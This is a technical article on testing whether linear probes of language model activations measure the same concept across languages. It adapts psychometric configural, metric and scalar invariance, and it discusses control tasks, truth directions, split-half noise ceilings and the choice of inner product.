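Millsap (2007) noted that studies of prediction invariance very rarely test measurement invariance on the same data, though nothing prevents it. *Evaluating Empirical Relationships Among Prediction, Measurement, and Scaling Invariance* (Moses, 2011) is an exception and evaluates both for 12 pairs of tests. Testing both takes little extra work with probes, because a researcher who has trained a probe in each language already has the labelled activations needed to calculate each language's difference between class means and within-class covariance. The researcher can then compare these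 directly instead of inferring them from the weights.

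## Configural invariance: the same concept in each group

Configural invariance requires every group to have the same number of latent variables, related to the indicators in the same pattern. The simplest equivalent for probes is that the concept must be linearly decodable in every group. For example, a researcher can train one probe on English texts and another on Spanish texts, then check whether each accurately classifies new texts in its own language. If no linear probe works in Spanish, there are no Spanish loadings to compare with the English ones.

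Success is less informative than failure because it shows only that each language has some direction that predicts the labels. The two directions may carry different concepts. Suppose the English texts come from a forum where 95% of the posts about wrong acts contain an insult, compared with 5% of the neutral posts. The Spanish texts mix court reports with chat messages, and 95% of the texts about wrong acts are formal, compared with 5% of the neutral ones. An English probe that detects only insults and a Spanish probe that detects only formality would both reach 95% accuracy without detecting wrongness.

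A stronger translation has three requirements:

- In each group, a probe performs better than controls that match the group's likely confounds.
- The concept has the same number of dimensions in each group.
- The concept has the same pattern of relations to other concepts in each group.

### Held-out texts and control tasks

Accuracy on the training texts is no evidence of decodability. Suppose a researcher has 64 labelled texts and activations with 2,048 coordinates. Let H be the 64 × 2,048 matrix with one activation in each row. If the points are in general position, which here means that no activation is a linear combination of the others, then for any list y of labels coded as +1 and −1 the equation Hw = y has the solution

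w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y

A linear probe can perfectly fit all 2⁶⁴ possible labellings of 64 texts. With 4,098 texts, twice the number of parameters in the probe, it can still fit half of all possible labellings.

Testing on held-out texts solves this problem, because a probe that has learned random labels gets only about half of new texts right. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports this check for probes that predict correctness in medical question answering. With shuffled training labels, the mean AUROC over all layers was 0.488, against 0.71 to 0.77 with the real labels. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive text has a higher projection than a random negative one.) But at the best layer for one model and register, the probe trained on shuffled labels reached 0.622. A researcher who picks the best layer for the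 real probe should therefore also pick the best layer for the control.

The paper concludes that its probe detects correctness rather than spurious structure, but shuffling the labels can't establish this. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every feature of the texts, so the insult probe would pass the same check.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a more demanding comparison. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task in new sentences only by recognising the word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control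 task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a comparison. The first layer of ELMo gave higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The same reversal could occur between two languages, which is a reason to build a control for each. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) does this for its part-of-speech data by assigning a random tag to each unique word.

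*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb in them, which makes them unlike natural language and lets a pure memoriser do best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. A gap in selectivity between English and Spanish could therefore be unrelated to the concept and arise because the activations reveal word identity more clearly in one language.

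The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control with random labels and takes high selectivity to mean that the model encodes the property. That conclusion is too strong unless the control preserves the likely confound. Mehrafarin and Konstas recognized that their probes could have predicted correct answers from a hidden state's position in the chain of reasoning alone, so they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes still did better, by a mean of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

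The same method identifies the insult probe. If the researcher shuffles the labels separately among English posts with an insult and posts without one, 95% of the insulting posts still have the label "wrong act". A control probe can then score 95% by detecting insults, so the original probe's selectivity is zero. With ordinary shuffled labels, its selectivity would have been 45 points.

Another control is a classifier trained on surface features of the text, such as word counts, which the probe must beat. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines this control with shuffled labels and a random compression of the activations to 64 features. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, requires both a control with random labels and the strongest surface classifier one can build. The results of controls also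 vary by chance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) runs one control with random labels and another with random directions, and measures each result in units of that control's own spread, because the two controls differ more in spread than in mean.

These controls test only for confounds that someone has thought of. A probe can pass them in both languages and still detect something different in each, so the translation also needs the other two requirements.

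### The number of dimensions

Negation makes it hard to count the dimensions along which true and false statements differ. Marks and Tegmark compared statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" with negated versions. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions separating true from false statements in the two sets were opposite in early layers, roughly orthogonal in middle layers and aligned in later ones. One explanation is that the model represents both truth and another feature, such as how closely the words in a statement are associated. Close association, as between "Paris" and "France", goes with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in France".

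Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, made this idea precise. Let s be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They model the activation of a statement about topic i as

h ≈ μ_i + s t_G + sp t_P

where μ_i is the mean activation for the topic. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while the polarity-sensitive direction t_P reverses under negation. The product sp is +1 whenever the statement would be true without its "not", so it behaves like the association feature.

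Affirmative statements alone separate along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. If the two components are orthogonal, the cosine between these directions is

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

The cosine is −1 if only t_P is present, 0 if the two are equally long and 1 if only t_G is present, which reproduces the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured the two components across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%, which implies a cosine of roughly −0.6. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had used in a closely related model, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G was dominant. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a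 universal property of truth.

Whether configural invariance holds therefore depends on the groups and the layer. If the groups are affirmative and negated statements, p is constant within each, so each has one latent variable and one direction. Both groups have the same number of dimensions, and a difference between their directions, t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, is a failure of metric invariance. If the groups are English and German and each contains both kinds of statement, each has two latent variables, s and sp, at a layer where both components are present. But if a model resolved negation a few layers later in German than in English, a researcher could count two dimensions in German and one in English at the same layer, although both languages end up with one.

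Bürger and colleagues counted dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. They subtracted each topic's mean activation and averaged its true and false statements separately, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth. For affirmative statements, one component explained about 60% of the remaining variance. When they included negated statements, two components explained more than 60%, and these nearly coincided with t_G and t_P (cosines of 0.98 and 0.97). Adding German translations produced no significant third component. This supports configural invariance between English and German, although counting the dimensions separately in each language would be a more direct test. The analysis can find only a few dimensions, since each statement type has only six topics and each topic contributes a single difference between true and false.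 Bürger and colleagues claim only that truth has at least two dimensions.

More recent studies disagree about whether one truth direction works for all statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* suggests that this depends on the model. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but did better than chance for all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes from seven datasets and found largely orthogonal directions. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements work on short conversations that end in a lie, but poorly on longer ones where the lie comes earlier. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) replaces the single direction with a multidimensional cone. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy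 of a Truth Direction*, studies how much of truth one direction captures in 14 small models and calls the dimensionality of truth "knowledge-dependent". If that is right, the number of dimensions could differ between two languages just because the model knows fewer facts in one of them.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist. They trained a probe on several domains at once, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe, and repeated the process. The first five directions all worked across the domains. This procedure can overstate the number of latent variables, because a probe's weights differ from the loadings. In the earlier example with loadings of (1, 0.8) and weights of (1, 0), removing the probe's direction leaves the second coordinate, which still rises with wrongness.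 A new probe would then find a second direction for the same latent variable.

Another of their experiments is more convincing. They used a method called LEACE to remove everything that a linear probe could use to predict truth in one domain, such as logical statements. If all domains shared a single direction, this would also prevent linear probes from predicting truth in the others. But probes retrained on the other domains still classified perfectly, so there must be several directions.

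### Relations to other concepts

In a questionnaire, the configural pattern specifies which items load on which factor. For example, an extraversion item should load on extraversion and not on anxiety. The coordinates of an activation are not assigned to concepts in this way, since any coordinate may respond to any concept. The relations between concepts can replace this pattern, because a direction for wrongness should have similar neighbours in every language.

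To test this, a researcher chooses several other concepts and estimates a direction for each one in each language. The mean-difference direction is a better choice than the probe weights, which also depend on the residual covariance. The researcher then calculates the cosine between every pair of directions within a language and compares the resulting matrices. In this invented example, the direction labelled "wrongness" in fact tracks insults in English and formality in Spanish:

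| Pair of directions | English cosine | Spanish cosine |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrongness" and insults | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| "Wrongness" and formality | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| "Wrongness" and harm | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Insults and formality | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Insults and harm | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Formality and harm | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.27. The three pairs without "wrongness" match exactly, so the problem is with that direction and not with Spanish in general. Real estimates would never match exactly, so the researcher can compare matrices from two halves of the English texts to see how much disagreement to expect from sampling. To test whether the agreement between languages exceeds chance, the researcher can shuffle the names of the concepts in one language. Four concepts have only 24 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.04, whereas six concepts have 720. Moral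 foundations such as care and fairness would be good choices for the extra concepts.

The comparison ignores rotations. If the same rotation turned every English direction into its Spanish counterpart, the two matrices would be identical even if no concept had the same direction in both languages. This suits a configural test, because equal directions are a requirement of metric invariance. But the test can't distinguish two concepts that have the same relations to all the others.

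A cosine of 0.1 between two probe directions may be due to chance, because activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than the space has dimensions. Ying and colleagues found fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. The cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.1 in 100 dimensions, compared with about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, where a cosine of 0.1 would be significant.

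They therefore weight the cosine between two probes by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

This equals the correlation between the two probes' projections over the test texts. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A researcher could also compare matrices of these correlations across languages, but the correlations depend on the choice of texts. If anger accompanies wrong acts more often in the Spanish texts, the correlation between the two probes rises there even if the directions are the same. Using translations of the same texts in both languages reduces this problem.

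### Language proficiency across nine corpora

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, show how good decoding can mislead. They trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict language learners' proficiency from 6,049 essays, drawn from nine corpora in seven languages. The levels ran from A1 for beginners to a combined top level, C+. The probes' inputs were activations from seven embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. In one test, they pooled all the corpora, trained on 80% of the essays and tested on the rest. In the other, they held out a whole corpus for testing. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises errors by their squared size and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

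| | Pooled corpora | Whole corpus held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Three surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The surface features were essay length, average sentence length and average word length. On a new corpus, the probes' advantage over these features shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so the activations added little to them.

The pooled score is also weak evidence of configural invariance. The corpora differ greatly in level. Only one of the 488 essays in a corpus by French-speaking learners of English is below B1, the third level, and only two of the 806 Italian essays are above B1. Corpus alone explains about 17% of the variance in level, calculated from the published counts. A probe can therefore gain accuracy by recognising the language or the essay topic. To test configural invariance, one would need to train a separate probe on each corpus, with controls,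 and compare how the probes' directions relate to concepts such as text length and formality.

The drop on held-out corpora does not show which kind of invariance fails. Different features might predict proficiency in different corpora, which would be a configural failure, or the corpora might share a latent variable with different loadings, which would be a metric failure. A scalar failure alone could produce a similar drop, because kappa depends on the predicted levels as well as the order of the essays. A probe that ranked the Italian essays perfectly but placed every essay one level too high would have a kappa of only 0.39. The linear probes on one model often predicted values outside the range of levels on held-out corpora, which suggests that shifts in intercept or scale contributed to the drop.

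The labels may not be invariant either. In one corpus, the level comes from the course that the learner attended, and in another from pairwise rankings by 37 judges. Since only English and Portuguese have more than one corpus, the study can't separate the effect of a new language from that of a new corpus.

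## Metric invariance: the same direction and the same scale

Metric invariance requires the loading vector λ to have the same direction and the same length in every group. Either condition can hold without the other. When a text becomes more wrong, its activation must move in the same direction in English and in Spanish, and equally far per unit of wrongness.

Suppose that projections on the English wrongness probe are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every class. In English, neutral texts have a mean projection of 0 and texts about wrong acts have a mean of 2. In Spanish, the means are 0.5 and 1.5. The midpoint between the means is 1 in both languages, so with equal base rates the English threshold is also the best one for Spanish. But the gap between the means is half as large in Spanish, so each mean is only one standard deviation from the threshold instead of two,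 and the probe's accuracy is 0.84 instead of 0.98. The AUROC is Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so it is 0.998 in English and 0.92 in Spanish.

Either a shorter loading vector or a rotated one could cause this. Suppose the activations have two coordinates with independent residuals of standard deviation 0.5, and the English probe weights are (1, 0). In the last row of the table, the Spanish loading vector is as long as the English one but at a 60° angle to it.

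| | λ | Length | Cosine with English | Gap on the English probe | Accuracy of the English probe | Accuracy of the language's own best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 98% | 98% |
| Spanish, shorter | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 84% | 84% |
| Spanish, rotated | (1, 1.73) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 84% | 98% |

The English probe can't distinguish the two Spanish cases, because its output depends on the Spanish vector only through w·λ, which is 1 in both. Training a new probe on Spanish texts shows which case holds. If the Spanish vector is shorter, the signal is weaker relative to the noise, and no probe can exceed 84% accuracy. If the vector is rotated, the new probe reaches 98%.

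Claiming the same direction and claiming the same scale also require different mathematical assumptions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that an angle between directions requires an inner product, fixed up to a constant factor, while a length also requires an absolute scale.

### Cosine similarity and Tucker's coefficient

The usual measure of whether two loading vectors have the same direction is the cosine of the angle between them:

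cos(λ_A, λ_B) = Σ λ_Ai λ_Bi / √(Σ λ_Ai² × Σ λ_Bi²)

The sums run over the coordinates i. Factor analysts call this formula Tucker's congruence coefficient and use it to decide whether two samples have produced the same factor. Burt introduced it in 1948 and Tucker's 1951 work made it popular, according to *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* (Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues, 2020). Multiplying all the loadings in one group by a positive constant leaves the coefficient unchanged, so it measures similarity in direction but not in length.

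By convention, a coefficient from 0.85 to 0.94 indicates fair similarity between two factors, and researchers treat factors with a coefficient above 0.95 as equal. The 0.95 limit comes from a 2006 study by Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge, who compared the coefficient with experts' judgements of whether factors were alike. Lovik and colleagues find general agreement that factors with a coefficient below 0.80 differ, but describe a huge grey area between 0.80 and 1.

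These numbers reflect the fact that questionnaire factor loadings, after the usual rotation, tend to be either positive or close to zero. Products of positive numbers raise the coefficient whether or not the patterns match. For example, if the loadings of a long one-factor scale are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, and a second group's loadings are an unrelated draw from the same range, the expected coefficient is about 0.36 / 0.373 = 0.96, and the two factors would count as equal. Factor analysts usually avoid this problem because they compare several factors at once, and each item loads highly on only one of them.

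Any coordinate of an activation may respond to any concept, with either sign, so unrelated directions have cosines near zero. Lovik and colleagues propose replacing each product in the cosine's numerator with its absolute value, which helps to match factors when some items have the wrong sign. This change would make the cosine misleading for probes, because two unrelated directions with normally distributed coordinates would score about 0.64 (2/π), and a Spanish direction exactly opposite to the English one would score 1.

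*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives a formula by which cosines between random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.022. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore 4.5 standard deviations above chance, but the directions are still 84° apart. If the English and Spanish loadings had equal lengths and a cosine of 0.1, projecting onto the English direction would capture only a tenth of the Spanish effect. A significant cosine only rejects the hypothesis that the directions are unrelated, whereas metric invariance requires them to be identical.

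Cosines between probes for different concepts in the same model are a better baseline than cosines between random directions. In *Don't Ask*, the cosines between probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity ranged from −0.45 to 0.54 across eight models, with a median absolute value of 0.26. A cosine of 0.5 between English and Spanish wrongness would therefore be no higher than the cosine between some pairs of different concepts.

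### The noise ceiling

A low cosine isn't proof of different directions either, because the researcher compares estimates, and each has sampling error. Let u be the true direction, of length one, and suppose that each of two independent estimates has a cosine of 0.6 with it. They can be written as

v₁ = 0.6u + 0.8e₁

v₂ = 0.6u + 0.8e₂

where the errors e₁ and e₂ have length one and are orthogonal to u. The cosine between the estimates is 0.36 + 0.64 e₁·e₂. In thousands of dimensions, two independent errors are nearly orthogonal, so the last term almost vanishes and the estimates agree at only about 0.36.

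Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for how much agreement to expect from the mean-difference direction. A researcher splits the texts into random halves, calculates a direction from each half, and takes the cosine between them. Let there be n texts per class before the split and m coordinates, each with standard deviation σ within a class, and let δ be the distance between the class means. Each half gives a difference vector whose coordinates have an error variance of 4σ²/n. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the expected dot product of the two vectors is δ², while the expected squared length of each is δ² + 4mσ²/n. Dividing one by the other gives

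E[cos] ≈ 1 / (1 + 4mσ² / (nδ²))

Varshney used 256 prompts per class to estimate directions separating harmful from harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose activations have 1,536 coordinates. The ratio δ/σ ranged from 33 to 61 across six layers, and the formula predicted split-half cosines of 0.978 to 0.994, within 0.0008 of the measured values. Harmful and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart, however, and with a ratio of 5 the same number of prompts would give an expected cosine of only 0.51.

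*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) measured the split-half agreement of sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba. It used 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in each language, spread over 25 topics, with ten topics reserved for choosing the layer. For natively written texts read at the last token, agreement in four models was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Probes still predicted sentiment above chance in every language. In the model with the lowest Yoruba agreement, 0.10, a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of the messages correctly, so decodability does not guarantee a reproducible direction.

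The comparison between languages inherits these errors. If the estimates have cosines of c_A and c_B with their true directions, the cosine between them is about c_A c_B times the true cosine. The split-half cosines within each language estimate c_A² and c_B², which gives the correction

corrected cosine = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB)

where r_AB is the cosine between the languages and r_AA and r_BB are the split-half cosines. This is the vector form of a correction that Spearman devised for correlations in 1904. Suppose that the English and Spanish directions have a cosine of 0.30, with split-half cosines of 0.36 in English and 0.40 in Spanish. The ceiling is √(0.36 × 0.40) = 0.38, so the corrected cosine is 0.79. The raw value suggests two quite different directions, but most of the disagreement comes from noise.

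The correction assumes that all three cosines are calculated from the same number of texts. Researchers more often calculate the cosine between languages from all their texts. Larger samples have smaller errors, so the ceiling must then be raised too. Said and colleagues do this with the Spearman–Brown formula, which turns a split-half value r into 2r / (1 + r) for the full sample. Under Varshney's model this adjustment is exact. The values 0.36 and 0.40 become 0.53 and 0.57, the ceiling becomes 0.55, and the corrected cosine is 0.55 instead of the 0.79 obtained without the adjustment.

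The correction also assumes that the errors in the two languages are independent. Translations violate this assumption because an unusual English text usually has an unusual Spanish translation, and the shared error raises the cosine between the languages. Said and colleagues compared directions from native Hausa and Yoruba texts with directions from the same texts after machine translation into English and back. All 15 cosines exceeded the ceiling, so the corrected values would be above 1. Vicidomini applies the same correction to matrices that describe the geometry of categories in different models, and treats a value above 1 as a sign that the correction's assumptions have failed. Vicidomini also always reports the raw value, because dividing by a low ceiling amplifies noise. With translations, one remedy is to estimate the English direction from one half of the translated pairs and the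 Spanish direction from the other half.

The halves must also be independent within each language. Messages about the same topic share vocabulary, so Said and colleagues keep each topic within one half. The estimates are still unstable. For one model, the Yoruba agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.28 depending on which topics they used for evaluation. A negative value leaves the correction undefined, and a small positive one could produce almost any corrected cosine.

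Splitting the sample can't remove an error that both halves share. In one model's averaged Yoruba activations, without a check on sentence length, the layer with the highest split-half agreement had a cosine of 0.94. But the sentiment direction at that layer had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for length, so it reflected length almost entirely. The corrected cosine could likewise approach 1 if wrong-act texts were longer than neutral ones in both English and Spanish, and would be too low if they were longer in only one language.

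### Testing whether a direction has rotated

A researcher can also compare the cosine between groups with the split-half cosines, without calculating a correction. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cosine between directions connected with false negatives and false positives with the agreement between two halves of the patients on each side, rather than with 1.

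Varshney applies a similar test to quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. With 8-bit weights, the mean-difference direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original. With 4-bit weights, the cosine was 0.965. This is about three standard deviations below the average split-half cosine within the 4-bit model (0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005), so Varshney concludes that the direction has rotated. Under the 0.95 cut-off from questionnaire research, the two directions would count as equal.

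The benchmark must be the agreement within the noisier group. Varshney uses the agreement within the quantized model because quantization can add noise. The choice matters more when comparing languages. The Yoruba directions hardly agree with each other, so an English benchmark of 0.87 would make almost any comparison with Yoruba look like a rotation.

For the 8-bit model, Varshney reports only that the test detected no movement. To claim that the direction stayed the same, a researcher would need an equivalence test, which means choosing an acceptable margin in advance and showing that the rotation lies within it. A claim of metric invariance needs the same kind of test. With 50 noisy texts per language, a researcher will rarely detect a rotation of any size.

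Using mean differences also helps. Said and colleagues found that mean differences had higher split-half agreement than logistic probe weights in all 23 combinations of model, language and reading method that they could compare.

### The choice of inner product

The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99. If a researcher divides the first coordinate by 10, the vectors become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and their cosine falls to 0.5, even though the activations still contain the same information.

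This can happen with real activations because some models, such as Gemma 3, concentrate much of their variance in one coordinate. If that coordinate also differs slightly between the poles of every concept, perhaps because the texts differ in length, all the directions can look alike. If sampling error in that coordinate dominates the estimated differences, the cosine between two estimates is close to 1 when the errors have the same sign and close to −1 when they don't.

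A cosine depends on an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The ordinary dot product gives all coordinates equal weight, and rescaling a coordinate amounts to choosing a different inner product. Yao and colleagues show which properties survive such a change. An invertible linear transformation can alter angles and lengths, but vectors on the same line stay on one line. If λ_B is a positive multiple of λ_A, the directions are therefore identical and their cosine is 1 under every inner product. If the two vectors don't lie on one line, then for any value between −1 and 1, some inner product gives that cosine, so a statement like "the directions are 80% similar" depends on which inner product is used.

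Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, explain why training doesn't determine the choice. A language model gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to exp(h·u_y), where h is the final activation and u_y is a vector for the word. For any invertible matrix M, replacing every u_y by Mu_y and h by (Mᵀ)⁻¹h leaves all the dot products h·u_y unchanged. The model's predictions stay the same, and training depends only on those, but the angles between the word vectors can change.

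They propose a principle for choosing. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to can. A causal inner product makes the directions of all such pairs orthogonal. Assuming that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary reveals little about one concept through the other, Park and colleagues arrive at the rule

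⟨a, b⟩ = a·Cov(u)⁻¹b

where Cov(u) is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. The principle doesn't determine a unique rule. In m dimensions it leaves m quantities free, and they set these to 1 for simplicity. In LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under this rule, and the exceptions mostly made sense, such as pairs of languages.

However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. It is therefore weak evidence that the rule captures meaning, especially since random directions in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the causal inner product to contrasts between languages, such as English and French, rather than using it to compare a concept's direction in one language with its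 direction in another. Park and colleagues state that their work doesn't address the activations of intermediate layers, which most probes read.

For intermediate layers, a more useful choice is the inverse of the residual covariance. If English and Spanish have the same Θ, the cosine becomes

λ_A·Θ⁻¹λ_B / √((λ_A·Θ⁻¹λ_A)(λ_B·Θ⁻¹λ_B))

The best English probe has weights Θ⁻¹λ_A. On Spanish texts it separates the classes by λ_A·Θ⁻¹λ_B / √(λ_A·Θ⁻¹λ_A) standard deviations, while the best Spanish probe separates them by √(λ_B·Θ⁻¹λ_B). The cosine is the ratio of the first to the second, so it measures how much of the best possible separation on Spanish texts the English probe achieves.

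This explains why (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) can count as either similar or different. If the residuals are independent with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, the first coordinate alone separates the classes almost perfectly, and the English probe retains 99% of the separation on Spanish texts. If the first coordinate has a residual standard deviation of 10 instead, it is no more informative than the others. The English probe retains only half the separation, and its accuracy is 64% even with the best threshold, compared with 76% for a Spanish probe.

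The researcher must use the same covariance matrix for both languages. Suppose that the loadings are (10, 1, 0) in both, and that the first coordinate has a residual standard deviation of 10 in English and 5 in Spanish. Dividing each language's loadings by its own standard deviations gives (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0), whose cosine is 0.95 even though the original loadings are equal. *Don't Ask* divides by the variance within the poles, which works for reading scores within one model. Repeating this separately in each language would mix differences in noise into a test of the loadings.

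### Fixing the unit of wrongness

A cosine compares only directions, so even a cosine of 1 doesn't test whether λ has the same length in both conditions. The length of the probe weights can't be used instead, because it depends on the regularization. For example, in one dimension with a loading of 2 and a residual variance of 0.25, discriminant analysis gives a weight of 2/0.25 = 8. Adding a ridge penalty of 0.25 reduces the weight to 2/(0.25 + 0.25) = 4, although the loading is still 2. Some researchers also discard the length on purpose. *Don't Ask* scales every probe to length one, so the length of its vectors can't be used to test whether a state moves the activations further in one condition than in another.

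The length of λ is meaningful only once we fix the unit of η. Doubling the loadings and halving the latent scores gives the same activations, since λη = (2λ)(η/2).

Factor analysts fix the unit of η by convention, often by setting the loading of one item or the variance of η to 1. When they test metric invariance, they need to fix the unit in only one group, because the equal loadings carry it over to the others, where the variance of η stays free. If all the Spanish loadings are half as large as the English ones, the model can still fit with equal loadings by making the Spanish latent variance a quarter of its true value. The test therefore can't detect a change that shortens all the loadings by the same factor, which is why it has 11 degrees of freedom rather than 12 for 12 items on one factor.

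The psychometric test of metric invariance therefore corresponds only to the first claim about probes, that the directions are equal. Testing whether the lengths are equal requires people in both groups who are known to have the same latent value, which questionnaires rarely provide. For language models, checked translations can serve as texts with the same latent value in both languages. For example, neutral texts can define 0 and a fixed set of texts about wrong acts can define 1, with Spanish translations of the same texts defining the same two values. The difference between the mean activations for the two sets then estimates λ in each language in the same unit, so the researcher can compare the lengths.

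Setting the latent variance to 1 separately in each language would make equal loadings look different when the base rates differ. If 20% of English posts and 45% of Spanish posts are about wrong acts, η has a standard deviation of 0.40 in English and 0.50 in Spanish. With a loading of 2 per unit in both languages, the standardized loadings would be 0.8 in English and 1.0 in Spanish.

Anchored poles make scales comparable only to the extent that the poles match across languages. *Don't Ask* creates its poles by instructing the model to be, for instance, happy or sad. If a researcher used this method in two languages and the model followed the Spanish instructions less fully, the difference between the Spanish poles would be shorter even if the loadings were equal. A translation that softens the description of a crime also shortens the difference, so raters should judge whether the two versions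 of each text are equally severe.

Sampling error also lengthens the estimates, and more so in the language with fewer texts. With n texts per class, the expected squared length of the estimated difference is δ² + 2mσ²/n. Suppose the true length δ is 5 in both languages, with m = 4,096 coordinates and a residual standard deviation σ of 1 in each. The estimated length would be about 8.1 with 200 English texts per class and about 13.7 with 50 Spanish texts per class, so the Spanish loadings would seem 1.7 times as long as the English ones. To avoid this, the researcher can split the texts in each language into halves, estimate the difference in each half, and take the dot product of the two estimates. The expected value of this dot product is the true squared length.

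A simpler check is to compare the gap between the mean projections of the poles in each language. This gap is an unbiased estimate of w·λ if the probe weights come from other texts. In the opening example, the gap is 1 in Spanish and 2 in English, so the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 would show that the probe has the same scale in both languages, but it would not prove that the whole vectors are equal.

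Varshney recommends a related method for quantized models, regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same texts. This can mislead when applied to translations. With equal base rates, the English projections have a total variance of 1.25, of which the labels account for 1. If the residuals of the two versions of a text are unrelated, the slope for the halved Spanish gap is 0.4 instead of 0.5. Under the same conditions, a fully invariant probe would have a slope of 0.8, which a researcher could easily misread as a shorter loading vector.

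The AUROC can't replace these checks. It falls when the gap shrinks and the noise stays the same, as in the opening example. But if the Spanish standard deviation also halved, to 0.25, the probe's AUROC and accuracy would be the same in both languages, even though a unit of wrongness would still move the Spanish projection only half as far.

Unequal loadings also make average scores hard to compare, because the bias varies with the amount of wrongness. In the opening example, a Spanish text projects 0.5 − η higher than an English text with the same η, so neutral Spanish texts project 0.5 too high and those about wrong acts project 0.5 too low. If 20% of the posts in each language are about wrong acts, the average projection is 0.4 in English and 0.7 in Spanish, and the probe flags 21% of the English posts and 30% of the Spanish ones. If 80% are about wrong acts, English has the higher average,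 at 1.6 compared with 1.3 in Spanish.

No single correction to the Spanish scores can fix both cases. The difference between the intercepts also depends on where η = 0 is set. If neutral texts define η = 0, the intercepts along the probe are 0 and 0.5. If η = 0 is the midpoint between neutral and wrong, they are both 1. Psychometricians therefore compare intercepts only after establishing equal loadings, because the difference between the groups is then the same at every value of η.

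## Scalar invariance: the same intercept and threshold

Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts to equal loadings. For a probe, this means that texts with the same latent value have the same expected projection in every group:

E[w·h | η, English] = E[w·h | η, Spanish] for every η

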